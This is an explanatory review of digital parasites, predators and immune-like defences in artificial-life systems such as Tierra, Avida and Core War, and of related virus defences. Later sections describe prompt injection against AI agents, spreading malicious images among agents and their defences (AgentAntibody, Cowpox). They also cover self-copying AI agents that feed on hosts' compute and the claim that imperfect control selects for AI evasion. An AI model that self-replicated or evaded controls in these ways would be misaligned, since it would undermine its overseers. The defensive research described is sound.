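The host's environment is a tape of random ones and zeros. A host of size n stores a pattern of n bits, chosen as the best available guess about the tape. The pattern starts with the tape's most common bit, continues with the bit that most often follows it, and so on. The simulation places the host at a random point on the tape, where it guesses the next n bits, going back to the start of its pattern after each mistake. Each guess costs c, and each correct one earns r. If a fraction p of the guesses are correct, the host's net reward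 is:

(p·r − c)·n

A parasite plays the same game, but it guesses the host's bits. Seoane and Solé tried parasites that guess the host's stored pattern and parasites that guess its behaviour, the bits it actually puts out. The reward for the parasite's correct guesses comes out of the host's reward. With q for the fraction the parasite gets right, s for its reward per correct guess and k for its size, the host is left with:

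(p·r − c)·n − q·s·k

Suppose a host makes 10 guesses, losing 0.5 for each guess and earning 1 for each correct one. If it is right 65% of the time, its net reward is 1.5. A parasite of size 4 makes 4 guesses and takes 0.5 from the host for each correct one. If it is right 70% of the time, it takes 1.4 of the host's 1.5. If the parasite also loses 0.3 for each guess, it keeps only 0.2, so the host loses seven times what the parasite gains.

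In the full simulation, the program duplicates any guesser that has saved enough reward, and larger guessers need to save more. So Turing parasites reproduce on their hosts' energy, which makes them parasites even though their copying uses none of the hosts' machinery. If the reward came from a separate pool, they would predict their hosts without harming them.

Seoane and Solé first let hosts flip some of their output bits at random to become less predictable. This also spoiled some of the hosts' own correct guesses. It helped the hosts only when parasites took an intermediate share of the reward. In runs with a host of size 10 and a parasite of size 4, a parasite that received 0.4 per correct guess died out even without the random flips, and one that received 0.7 survived even on a completely random host.

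They then attached an unchanging parasite of size 1 to every host in a world with room for 1,000. The hosts' average size rose, because small hosts were easier to predict and lost more to their parasites. But the community collapsed in environments that hosts without parasites could survive.

When the parasites could evolve too, both sides often kept getting larger. Some runs went through long periods without change, and in some the parasites shrank back to simple forms for hundreds of generations while the hosts stayed complex. Seoane and Solé saw no sign of the growth slowing and suggested that it might be open-ended. However, they stopped the simulations when hosts outgrew the tape, which was 50 bits long in the runs they show, so their suggestion is a long extrapolation from small machines.

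If a parasite in this model ends up with no host, or with one that is too small for it, the simulation moves it into the host population, where it has to guess the outside tape.

Seoane and Solé think their results apply wherever one population lives by predicting another "without contributing anything back", and mention traders who anticipate each other's moves. This description covers more than parasitism among replicators. A trader who anticipates another's orders takes money, but the trading strategy is a parasite in the strict sense only if the money helps it spread, for instance because other traders copy whatever is profitable.

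### What makes a medium open to parasites

The parasites in these four systems take different things from their hosts and arose in different ways.

| System | What the parasite takes | What it provides for itself | The host's direct loss | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Use of the copying routine | Processor time and memory | None | Mutation |
| Avida | Processor cycles | Copying code | The cycles taken | Added by researchers |
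| Stringmol | Another program's work of copying | A sequence that the copier will bind | Time spent copying | Mutation |
| Turing parasites | Reward | Its own guessing machinery | The reward taken | Built into the model |

Spirov describes parasitism as inevitable and says it arose with the very first replicators. That fits Tierra, and it fits Stringmol, where programs exist by copying others and any mutant that still binds can benefit. But *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* reports that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, so researchers had to add them. Ray had expected design to matter this much, writing that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which relations between organisms are possible.

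One condition for parasitism is that a program can execute code it does not own. Tierra and Core War both allow this. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) notes that Core War programs can read, write and execute every instruction in memory. Tierra also makes this easy to do by accident, because the simulator matches a jump's pattern without checking whose code contains it. *Tierra's missing neutrality* identifies this matching as the way Tierra's organisms interact. If jumps used exact addresses, as in most machine languages, a program that had lost its copying routine would need the address of a neighbour's routine, and would lose access to that routine when the neighbour died.

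The copying code must also be long enough for a program to benefit from omitting it. 0045aaa lacks 35 of the ancestor's 80 instructions. In the Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues, the compact copiers use only about four of their 32 bytes for copying. Every program there has the same length, so one without copying code would be no quicker to copy and would gain at most about four bytes of free space.

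Such a program could in principle still use its partner's copying code. The simulator runs the joined pair from the first byte, so if the first program neither halts nor jumps back, execution continues into its partner's code. A block-copy instruction there could write the first program over the second. The copying would probably stop when it overwrote the instruction carrying it out. A partner that loses its code this way is dead, which resembles predation more than parasitism.

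The harm a parasite does to its host also depends on how many programs can use the host's machinery at once. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* models a trade-off between copying one's own genetic information and making the machinery that does the copying. If other replicators can use the machinery, a replicator that makes less of it and more copies of itself has an advantage. In Tierra, any number of instruction pointers can run the same routine at the same time, so a host loses nothing when parasites use its code. In Stringmol, a program that copies a parasite loses time it could have spent copying its own kind.

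On ordinary computers, any program with permission can use the operating system's command for copying files. An AI agent that consists of a few text files could therefore copy itself with one line and would gain nothing from running another agent's copying code. But processor time and access to a language model cost money, so a parasite among such agents would more likely resemble those in Avida, which copy themselves with their own code but use their hosts' processor time.

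## Predators: programs that destroy others and gain by it

A parasite in Tierra can run a neighbour's copying code but cannot damage it, because programs can write only to memory they own. In worlds without that protection, a program can kill its neighbours, and in a few worlds it can also use the resources they had gathered.

A predator kills its victim and gains resources from it. Parasites, by contrast, depend on hosts that go on working. Competitors can also kill without being predators. For example, a newborn in Avida that overwrites its neighbour gains only the cell. A predator does better with a victim than with an empty cell, because it gets energy or materials that the victim had collected.

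Destroying a competitor may also leave more resources for the program that destroyed it. That alone does not make the program a predator, because every other program that uses the same resources gains as much.

### The predator–prey equations

In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently published the same pair of equations for a population of prey and the predators that eat them:

dN/dt = r·N − a·N·P

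dP/dt = e·a·N·P − m·P

N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Each prey animal multiplies at a rate r, with no limit on its food. Predators kill a·N·P prey per unit of time. Each predator kills a fraction a of the prey in that time, so its kills double when the number of prey doubles, and it never gets full. The conversion efficiency e is the number of new predators per kill, and m is the rate at which predators die.

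Both populations hold steady when each one's gains equal its losses. For the prey, this means r = a·P, so P = r/a. For the predators, it means e·a·N = m, so N = m/(e·a). With r = 1, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the populations balance at 100 predators and 500 prey. The prey then produce 500 offspring per unit of time, and the predators kill 0.01 × 500 × 100 = 500. Those kills yield 50 new predators, which replace the 50 that die.

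The prey's copying rate r appears only in the formula for the number of predators. If the prey copy themselves twice as fast, there are eventually 200 predators and still 500 prey. If the predators instead become better at turning kills into offspring, so that e = 0.25, the prey fall to 200 and the predators stay at 100.

Populations that start away from this balance circle around it. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and reduce the prey until the predators starve and the prey recover. With the numbers above, a small disturbance produces a cycle of about nine units of time. Such cycles don't prove predation, because Tierra's parasites and hosts go through similar ones even though the parasites don't kill other programs.

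If e is zero, the second equation has only its death term and the predators die out. An agent that gains nothing from killing others must therefore get its resources some other way.

### Core War: killing without feeding

Core War, the programming game that inspired Coreworld, dates from 1984. Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a language made for the game. The simulator loads them into a ring of memory, typically 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. Every warrior starts with one process, which has its own instruction pointer, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction at a time.

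A process dies when it executes an illegal instruction, such as DAT, which marks a cell as data. A warrior can start more processes, and it loses when all its processes are dead. If no warrior has lost by the last cycle, the round is a draw, according to *CodeClash* (2025), a software engineering benchmark that includes the game.

Because nothing protects a warrior's code, the simplest attack is to write DATs across the memory so that an opponent may execute one. Other warriors search for the enemy before striking, or copy themselves to many places so that no single hit is fatal. *Listing by types of components*, a catalogue of Core War techniques, includes "stunners", which make an opponent start many useless processes. The opponent still gets only one instruction per turn, so its useful processes slow down.

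Core War's warriors destroy each other but gain no memory or processor time by it. Any warrior could already use the memory its opponent occupied, and after a kill the winner still executes one instruction per turn. A type of warrior called a vampire comes closest to feeding on its opponent. It scatters jump instructions instead of DATs, and an opponent's process that executes one jumps to code the vampire has chosen, so the vampire captures some of its opponent's processor time. Typically, though, it makes the captured processes start more processes and wipe the memory, which helps it win but does not produce copies of it. If the captured processes copied the vampire instead, it would be a parasite.

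### Digital Red Queen

People have long written the warriors in Core War. In *Digital Red Queen*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve them instead. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that a species has to keep evolving just to hold its position, because its competitors, predators and parasites are evolving too. If prey and their predators both become 10% faster, the predators catch no more than before.

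The search starts with one warrior. In each round, the researchers evolve a new warrior to do well in a battle against all the earlier ones at once. The algorithm keeps an archive of warriors, sorted by how many processes each one starts and how much memory it uses. It picks a warrior from the archive at random, has GPT-4.1 mini (a small model from 2025) modify it, and runs the battle. If the modified warrior outscores the one stored for its kind of behaviour, it replaces it. The search did significantly worse without this variety, when the researchers reduced the archive to a single place.

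The scoring rewards killing. A battle between two warriors spreads two points evenly over its length, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's points. A warrior that kills its opponent a quarter of the way through scores 1.75, and the opponent scores 0.25. If both survive, each scores 1. A kill therefore helps a warrior have descendants, but only because the researchers' algorithm breeds from high scorers. The survivor would get the same points if its opponent had crashed through its own mistake.

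In the first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 283 of them, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and each defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human ones on average. Warriors that the language model wrote without any search beat an average of 1.7%.

The second experiment ran the full sequence of rounds from 96 different starting warriors. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors, and champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of them. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them.

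Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code stayed as varied as before. This suggests that a few general ways of fighting work against most opponents and that programs can implement them in many ways. The convergence is weak. It shows up only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. All the runs used the same language model, whose biases could account for some of the similarity, though they would probably have made the code more alike too.

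The researchers did not let the old champions change, whereas in an ecology both sides adapt and an extinct opponent no longer matters. The version closest to an ecology is probably the one in which each new warrior trained only against its immediate predecessor. There, many champions formed rock-paper-scissors loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against the whole history of champions cut the number of loops by 77%. Even so, warriors trained against only a short history also became more general.

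### Predators that evolved from prey

In Avida, a predator can feed directly on the programs it kills. Fortuna and colleagues explain that predators there find their victims by moving and sensing, whereas a parasite can infect any host that shares a task with it. Experiments on predators therefore usually place the programs on a map, while those on parasites often let any parasite meet any host.

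Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, added an attack instruction to Avida's language that mutation could insert into a genome. Each world started with nine identical prey, which wandered at random over a grid of 251 by 251 cells. Each cell grew up to one unit of food, and an organism had to collect ten units before it could reproduce. An organism that killed another gained 10% of the food its victim had eaten. A predator that caught only prey holding ten units each would need ten kills per offspring, or e = 0.1 in the equations.

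Predators did evolve, and the researchers followed 30 worlds with predators for about 19,500 prey generations, along with 30 worlds where attacks were impossible. They used "behavioural intelligence" to mean only the share of executed instructions that used information from the senses. It reached 9.4% in prey that had evolved with predators and 5.0% in prey that had not. Adding barriers to complicate the landscape made no detectable difference.

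To test whether the prey were getting better at escaping, the researchers took predators from the middle of a run and put them with prey from earlier and later times. The predators' rate of successful attacks was highest against the earliest prey and about a third lower against the latest. The prey kept improving even during a long stretch when they hardly increased their use of the senses. They tried new ways of moving and turning, and 27 of the 30 populations settled on moving much more than prey without predators did.

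Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase. In an arms race, each side pushes the same trait further, as when predators evolve sharper claws and prey evolve thicker shells. In a strategy chase, the prey switch to a different behaviour that is no more complex but that the predators cannot yet handle. The experiment showed both, since sensing became more elaborate throughout the run while movement did not keep escalating.

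The prey also became better at finding food. When the researchers stopped prey from seeing food, those that had evolved with predators lost 9.8% of their fitness, while those that had evolved without predators lost hardly any. In worlds without predators, a typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests against populations that had not. This is the strongest result in the study, because the winners beat their rivals in the environment where the rivals had evolved.

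However, attacks always failed when there were fewer than 700 prey. This rule kept prey numbers comparable between runs, but it also prevented predators from wiping out the prey, so the experiment cannot show whether the two would have lasted together without it.

The payoff from a kill also affects whether predators evolve. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, ran a similar Avida world in which half of the newborn prey were poisonous. They gave predators 25% of a victim's food, because at 10% most populations did not evolve a stable group of predators in the time available. Predators in the earlier study evolved at 10%, but they had four times as long to do so and no poisonous prey.

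Under these equations, more efficient predators need fewer prey, which may be why efficiency matters so much. In the worked example, predators need 500 prey to maintain their numbers when e = 0.1 but only 200 when e = 0.25. If the environment has room for just 400 prey, only the more efficient predators can live there.

Lehmann and colleagues also varied the strength of the poison. A predator that ate a poisonous animal lost some of its stored food, about a tenth of it at a poison level of 0.1. Above a level of 0.2, nearly all predator populations evolved to avoid poisonous prey. A quarter of the newborn prey were harmless but could evolve to change their appearance. When the poison was strong enough that predators avoided prey that looked poisonous, these mimics evolved to look poisonous too.

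### A world of 60,000 agents

Avida's organisms are short programs. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, instead gave each agent a small neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. The agents had no goal or reward. Each had to collect water, energy and biomass to stay alive, and with enough of them could produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. The largest worlds had over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents at once.

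An agent could attack and kill every other agent in the three-by-three square in front of it. A dead agent dropped its resources, and the attacker could eat them if no other agent got there first. An agent that did this was a predator, but it could also graze, and its victims belonged to the same population. The Lotka–Volterra equations do not describe this world well, because they model predators and prey as separate populations.

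The researchers compared agents that could see the cells around them with agents that could not. In the largest worlds, sighted agents attacked in about 1.5% of their actions and made 0.73 kills per attack, while blind agents attacked in 6.5% and made 0.24 kills per attack. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 1.1 kills per hundred actions for the sighted agents and 1.6 for the blind ones, so vision made attacks more accurate without increasing kills per action. Worlds with sighted agents also supported almost three times as many agents, about 63,000 on average against 23,000.

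The comparison is harder to interpret in smaller worlds, where some blind populations also made many kills per attack, with an average above one in two runs. The researchers saw blind agents crowd into corners, where an attack in any direction was likely to hit someone. A high kill rate therefore does not always mean that agents have learned to hunt. It also does not measure how often killers ate what their victims dropped, and an attacker could also benefit by removing a competitor for food.

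The researchers found clearer evidence that selection acted on attacking when they weakened the attack. At full strength, one hit killed any agent. When they halved the damage, killing took more than one hit, so the ability to attack gave an agent less advantage and evolution refined it less. Agents attacked much less often, made fewer kills per attack and spent more time eating, and the population grew.

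### What each world permits

In the Z80 soups, a copier reproduces by overwriting its partner. But it gains only a cell, which it would also gain from a partner made of random bytes, so this is competition for space rather than predation. This is true both in *Computational Life* (2024), in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues first grew Z80 copiers, and in the later soup that Cicala and colleagues built, where no program could take another's reward for solving a task.

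In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave Z80 programs stores of energy and an instruction for draining a partner's store. A program that drained its partner and then overwrote it would be a predator, but the evolved programs rarely used the instruction.

The table compares what one program can do to another in each world. Avida has two rows because researchers added parasites and predators in separate experiments. Its organisms have private memory, so they can affect each other only through instructions or rules that the simulator provides.

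| World | Read another's code | Run it | Overwrite it | Take its energy | Exploitation that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though vampires capture processes | Killing without feeding |
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | No | No | Parasites that run a neighbour's copying code |
| Avida with parasites | No | No | No | Yes, by infection | Parasites that use the host's processor time |
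| Avida with an attack instruction | No | No | No, but an attack kills | Yes, 10% or 25% of the victim's food in the main experiments | Predators |
| Z80 soups without energy stores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reproduction by overwriting |
| Z80 soup with energy stores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a loss | Reproduction by overwriting, with little theft |

Each system's permissions limited how its programs could exploit one another. No organism in Tierra could become a predator, because only the reaper could kill. A parasite like Tierra's could not arise in Avida, where no organism can run another's code. Programs fed on their victims only in worlds where energy could pass between programs.

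On an ordinary computer, a program can destroy another if it has permission to delete the other's files. To gain as a predator, it would also need to take over something the victim held, such as credit in an account that pays for processor time.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what will evolve in a new world. Researchers designed the infection mechanism and the attack instruction in Avida so that parasites and predators could exist, and people wrote Core War's first warriors to kill. Of the kinds of exploitation in the table, only the parasitism in Tierra and the overwriting in the Z80 soups arose without a rule or instruction made for the purpose. The worlds also differ in the length of their programs, in how jumps work and in whether programs meet only their neighbours, and any of these differences could matter as much as permissions. The Z80 soups are also not independent cases, since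 they share a design and several researchers.

Much depends on factors other than open memory. Coreworld kept Core War's open memory, but a cooperative mixture of instructions took over there instead of the warriors.

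## Immune-like defences and the arms races they start

When parasites or predators hold a population back, any heritable change that protects its carriers tends to spread. Parasites or predators that can still exploit the changed population then spread too. Ray called such a sequence in Tierra an arms race, although the two sides kept switching methods instead of just pushing one trait further.

An immune-like defence is a heritable or learned means of detecting, blocking or removing exploiters. Inherited resistance works without detection. The host lacks something the exploiter needs, or has code that makes the exploiter's attempt fail, and its offspring inherit the same protection. To distinguish self from non-self, a defender compares new material with a record of what belongs or of what has done harm before. Hunting defences look for exploiters beyond their own host and remove them there.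 They can do the most damage when they go wrong, because they act on machines other than the defender's own.

### Tierra's arms race

The parasite 0045aaa, which reproduces by running a neighbour's copying routine, persisted indefinitely alongside Tierra's ancestor program. Ray then placed it between two copies of 0079aab, a program one instruction shorter than the ancestor. The parasite reproduced a little at first but soon died out. In soups that Ray left to evolve, programs of length 79 sometimes dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to invade.

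Ray did not explain in that paper how the immunity worked, but *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) reports that parasites can get round it by measuring themselves again before each copy. A parasite normally measures itself once and keeps its address and length in its processor's registers. Measuring again would help only if the host's code had changed those registers, so running 0079aab's copying routine probably left the wrong numbers in them.

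Parasites of length 51 occasionally overcame the host's immunity. Ray tested fifteen genotypes of that length against 0079aab, and fourteen failed to invade. The other, 0051aao, settled into a stable cycle with the immune host. It descended from 0045aaa in a single step, in which seven instructions of unknown origin replaced instruction 39. That position is at the end of the reproduction loop, where a parasite would have to branch off to measure itself again. Ray did not work out what the new instructions did.

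Other hosts evolved to profit from parasites. Ray's example of a hyper-parasite, 0080gai, is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. The ancestor's copying routine returns the instruction pointer to the caller, but 0080gai's jumps to 0080gai's own reproduction loop, so the pointer of a parasite using the routine never gets back to the parasite's code. The loop splits off the copy just made, which is still the parasite's offspring.

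The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every birth. When the captured processor runs this measuring code, its registers are set to the address and length (80) of 0080gai, so from then on it copies the hyper-parasite.

Each parasite gets one offspring and spends the rest of its processor time making hyper-parasites. A lineage whose members leave at most one offspring each cannot grow, and it shrinks whenever a member dies before reproducing. This is probably why the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct.

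Nothing in 0080gai detects a parasite. Its code would capture any processor that ran it, so its resistance is inherited and also benefits it. The ancestor measures itself only for its first copy, which takes 26 more instructions than each later one, so measuring for every copy should add only about 3% to the instructions needed per copy.

With the parasites gone, close relatives filled the soup, and programs that could reproduce only in groups took over. One of them, 0061acg, is 61 instructions long. When it jumps back to measure itself, it uses a pattern found at the end of a genome instead of the beginning. It can therefore reproduce only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, so that the pointer lands at the end of that neighbour and runs on into the start of 0061acg.

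Ray thought the benefit was a smaller genome. The ancestor marks twelve places in its code with patterns of four instructions. The social programs had shortened their patterns to three instructions, but only eight patterns of that length exist. Neighbours could use some patterns for two purposes by catching each other's jumps.

Cheaters then invaded, including 0027aab, a program 27 instructions long. It sits between two cooperating programs and captures the pointer as it passes from one to the other. It keeps the pointer just long enough to put its own address and length in the registers, so the cooperating program's processor then copies the cheater. Hyper-parasites had captured parasites in the same way.

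The sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray wrote in 1994 that immunity evolved in only some runs, and hyper-parasites only sometimes. He also found that the soup's genetic diversity usually stayed near a steady level but occasionally dropped sharply, often because parasites had found a way past the hosts' immunity and displaced many other genotypes. The successful genotype's descendants then diversified until the variety recovered.

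### Matching and escape in Avida

Ray's account follows a few genotypes he picked from his soups. In Avida, researchers can run the same contest many times and compare the results with runs that had no parasites.

In Avida, a host is resistant to any parasite that shares none of its logic operations. A host cannot resist all parasites by performing no operations, because it needs at least one to obtain resources.

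Zaman and colleagues used this rule in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Their hosts could live by performing any of nine operations, and the harder ones brought no greater reward than the easy ones. They measured an operation's complexity by the smallest number of NAND instructions it requires, from one for NOT to five for EQU, which tests whether two bits are equal. Every run began with a host that could perform only NOT. Fifty populations evolved with parasites and fifty without, each for 500,000 updates.

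EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. In an earlier experiment without parasites, it had evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but there the experimenters had rewarded harder operations more. The parasites had an effect of similar size without that extra reward. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than hosts that kept their parasites but more complex than hosts that never had any.

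It is not obvious why the hosts' operations kept getting harder, since hosts and parasites might have cycled forever among a few easy ones. The first new operation that a host lineage evolved was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT, and a hard operation gives no special protection against a parasite that performs it.

Zaman and colleagues attribute the rise to the parasites' "memory". Most hosts performed a single operation, but parasites evolved to perform four or five, including some that hosts had already abandoned. A host could therefore escape only by evolving an operation that few parasites performed, which was usually a harder one.

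They tested this with pairs of mutants instead of populations. They picked one host resistant to the current parasite, then one parasite able to infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Only one type survived each step, so parasites gained nothing by keeping old operations, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the pairs also lacked the competition and diversity of a whole population.

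The researchers also let hosts evolve against parasites that could not adapt to them. When they replayed the changing mix of parasites recorded in an earlier run, the hosts wiped out the parasites in 30 of 50 runs, including 12 in which the parasites had also died out in the original run. When they instead kept the varied mix from the halfway point fixed, the hosts wiped it out in only 3 of 49 runs. A varied enough mix of parasites could evidently persist without adapting.

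Coevolution also changed the effects of mutations on the hosts. Mutations that swapped one operation for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts could change operations faster, so their lineages were more likely to survive.

Resistance slows replication because, as Fortuna and colleagues point out, performing more operations, or harder ones, takes a larger genome, which takes longer to copy. Theorists use trade-offs of this kind to explain why resistance does not always spread to a whole population.

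### Recognising what does not belong

The hosts in Tierra and Avida inherited their defences and never identified an intruder. To detect an intruder, a program needs some way to distinguish it from everything else in memory.

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes an algorithm based on the immune system's T cells. The body makes T cells with partly random receptors, and the thymus destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins, so whatever a surviving cell binds to is probably foreign. The algorithm, called negative selection, does the same with strings of bits.

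Suppose the data to protect consist of the four strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The algorithm generates random strings and discards any that agree with a protected string in at least two consecutive positions. It discards 1000, for instance, because its last three bits agree with 0000. The string 1101 has no two consecutive bits in common with any of the four, so the algorithm keeps it as a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 1100, the first three bits match the detector and the algorithm reports a change.

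Few detectors are needed. Let P_match be the probability that two random strings match. A single detector misses a random changed string with probability 1 − P_match, so N independent detectors all miss it with probability:

P_fail = (1 − P_match)^N ≈ e^(−P_match·N)

Solving for N gives:

N ≈ −ln(P_fail) / P_match

Forrest and colleagues used strings of 32 bits and required eight consecutive bits to agree. Any particular run of eight bits agrees with probability 1/256. A run can start at 25 places, and each place after the first adds only half as much probability, because a new run begins there only if the bit before it disagrees. P_match is therefore about 13/256, or 0.05 (exactly, 0.0502). To catch a change 90% of the time, P_fail must be 0.1, which requires N = 2.303 / 0.0502 ≈ 46 detectors.

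This number does not depend on how much data the detectors protect, but finding the detectors takes more work as the data grow, because fewer random strings survive the comparison. Getting 46 detectors for 8 protected strings takes about 69 random strings. For 128 protected strings, the researchers had to generate about 35,000, and by their formula 256 would take more than 24 million. They suggested limiting this work by requiring longer runs of agreement as the data grow.

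In tests with 128 random strings, the 46 detectors caught 84% of changes, somewhat fewer than predicted. Against a real virus called Timid, ten detectors were enough to catch it in every trial, because it adds 300 bytes to the file it infects, which gives the detectors many chances. Giving each computer its own random detectors also helps. If one set misses an intrusion 26% of the time, five independent sets all miss it about 0.1% of the time.

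The method does not detect deletions, and it could miss a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the protected program. The Tierra parasite 0045aaa is close to such a virus. It is a shortened copy of the ancestor with one bit changed, so its code would be difficult to recognise as foreign. Forrest and colleagues proposed cutting the data into pieces of a different length on each computer, which makes it harder to build a virus from familiar pieces but would not help against a shortened copy of the host.

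Negative selection also assumes that the protected data stay the same. Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, objected that users constantly install and update software, so a computer has no stable self. A body can reject nearly everything unfamiliar with little harm, but a false alarm on a computer may lead someone to delete a program they need. Kephart thought a false alarm could do much more harm than the virus, and that users might switch off their protection after one.

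His design therefore presumes that new software is harmless. Monitors watch for changed files and for behaviour typical of viruses, and when one raises an alarm the system scans for known viruses. If it finds none, it runs and copies a set of decoy programs meant only to attract infection. A decoy that changes almost certainly contains a virus. The system then looks for a sequence of 16 or 24 bytes that occurs in every captured sample and is unlikely to occur in legitimate software. It estimates that likelihood from half a gigabyte of ordinary programs. Because the scanner tolerates a few mismatches with this signature, it can also catch variants of the virus.

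The complete system described in *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart et al., 1995) was still a prototype, but there is strong evidence that its capture and analysis parts worked. Decoys in IBM's laboratory had captured more than 2,000 viruses, and one expert working half-time could do the analysis for which some competitors employed a dozen people.

A similar approach now protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an email or file contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a library of records called antibodies. Each one describes what a suspicious passage tells the agent to do, how the passage presents the request, and how the request relates to the user's task. It also lists conditions that rule out a match and specifies a response, such as blocking one action or asking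 the user.

The system writes a new antibody when the user reports a harmful action that no existing antibody caught, and narrows the antibody responsible when the user reports a false alarm. It removes names, accounts and web addresses from the part of each antibody used for recognition, so that one antibody can cover many versions of an attack.

Agents that started with an empty library let 35% of the first five attacks succeed, averaged over three benchmarks. After 80 attacks, the overall success rate had fallen to 6.1%, and the library held between two and three antibodies on average. Storing the exact text of past attacks worked far worse. On one benchmark, where the harmful requests resembled legitimate ones, every attack succeeded against this version, compared with 2.5% against the full system.

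These defences can also make agents worse at ordinary tasks, and they cost money. With no attacks, agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, completed 70.0% of the tasks in one benchmark without the defence, 63.3% with antibodies and 60.0% with a starter set written by volunteers. The defence used $6.50 of model calls. The agents cost $244.50 to run across the seven set-ups compared, so if each set-up cost about the same, the defence added nearly a fifth to the cost of running the agents.

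The researchers drew the attacks at random from fixed collections, so the results show that the defence learns, but not how long it would hold up against attackers who adapt to it.

### Cures that copy themselves

Kephart also wanted defences to spread. In his proposal, a computer that finds a virus removes it and sends its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the virus's signature and repair instructions. Infected neighbours clean themselves and pass the signal on. Clean neighbours keep the information, which immunises them, but do not pass it on, so the signal stops where the infection stops.

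IBM had not built this part, but Kephart's models suggested it would work well, especially where each computer has few neighbours. He worried that false alarms, software bugs or deliberate abuse could trigger false signals, and thought the system would need safeguards against them.

In August 2003, someone released Welchia, also called Nachi, a worm that spread a cure with none of these safeguards. It targeted Blaster, a worm that had been infecting Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had already patched. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reported that Welchia entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster if it was there and tried to download the patch. It could also enter some computers through a second flaw. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* added that Welchia would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

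Welchia did a lot of harm in its search for computers to fix. The notice listed heavy network traffic and random restarts among the worm's symptoms. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat*, Welchia slowed systems at Air Canada and several other companies, in some cases causing nearly as much trouble as Blaster. In a post to a security mailing list, Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a report that Welchia had made three quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable, and called it the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

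It is debatable whether Welchia was an antibody, a predator or a second infection. Like an antibody, it removed an intruder and left the computer immune to it. But a host makes and can regulate its own antibodies, while the people who ran these computers had not asked for Welchia and could not switch it off.

Welchia does not fit the definition of a predator, because it gained nothing from Blaster that it could not have got from any unpatched computer. It was closer to a competitor that kills its rival for space, though an odd one, because each patch it installed closed the hole it used to get in. For a computer's owner, Welchia was a second infection that also delivered a vaccine. Kephart's signal would have run only on computers with the immune system installed and would have stopped at clean ones. Both limits address the harm Welchia did.

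*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for groups of AI agents that chat in pairs and store the images they exchange. A malicious image held by one agent can spread through the group and cause harmful outputs. The researchers assumed that a defender controls only a few of the agents. Each defending agent uses a language model to check its outputs for harmful content. If the check finds some, the agent produces a "cure", a harmless image that ranks above the malicious one when other agents search their memory. Those agents then retrieve the cure and pass it on instead.

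Wu and colleagues start from a standard equation for an infection without a cure:

dr/dt = β·r·(1 − r)/2 − γ·r

Here r is the infected share of the agents, β is the probability that an infected agent infects its partner in a conversation, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in each round. If β is greater than 2γ, r settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the infection disappears. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, r settles at three quarters. Raising γ above 0.4 would eliminate the infection.

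The cure lowers the infection rate β and raises the recovery rate γ. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the cure eventually clears the infection from the whole group if it converts infected agents faster than the malicious image converts cured ones. An agent stays immune only while it keeps the cure in its collection.

Like Welchia, a cure of this kind spreads through agents whose owners never installed it. That hardly matters if one organisation runs all the agents. If the agents have different owners, the defender would be changing other people's systems, and a faulty cure would spread as easily as a good one.

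### Imperfect containment and evasion

Exploiters that a defence misses can go on to reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this to AI systems that can evolve. They compare control measures to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and argue that any control "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control". Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarised their advice as keeping human control over the reproduction of AI systems "absolute and complete".

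The argument is right about the direction of selection, and Tierra provides a small example. Of the fifteen parasites of length 51 that Ray tested, only one could invade the immune host, but that was enough to restart the arms race. Selection can only favour evaders that exist, though, so the outcome also depends on whether one arises before the population dies out.

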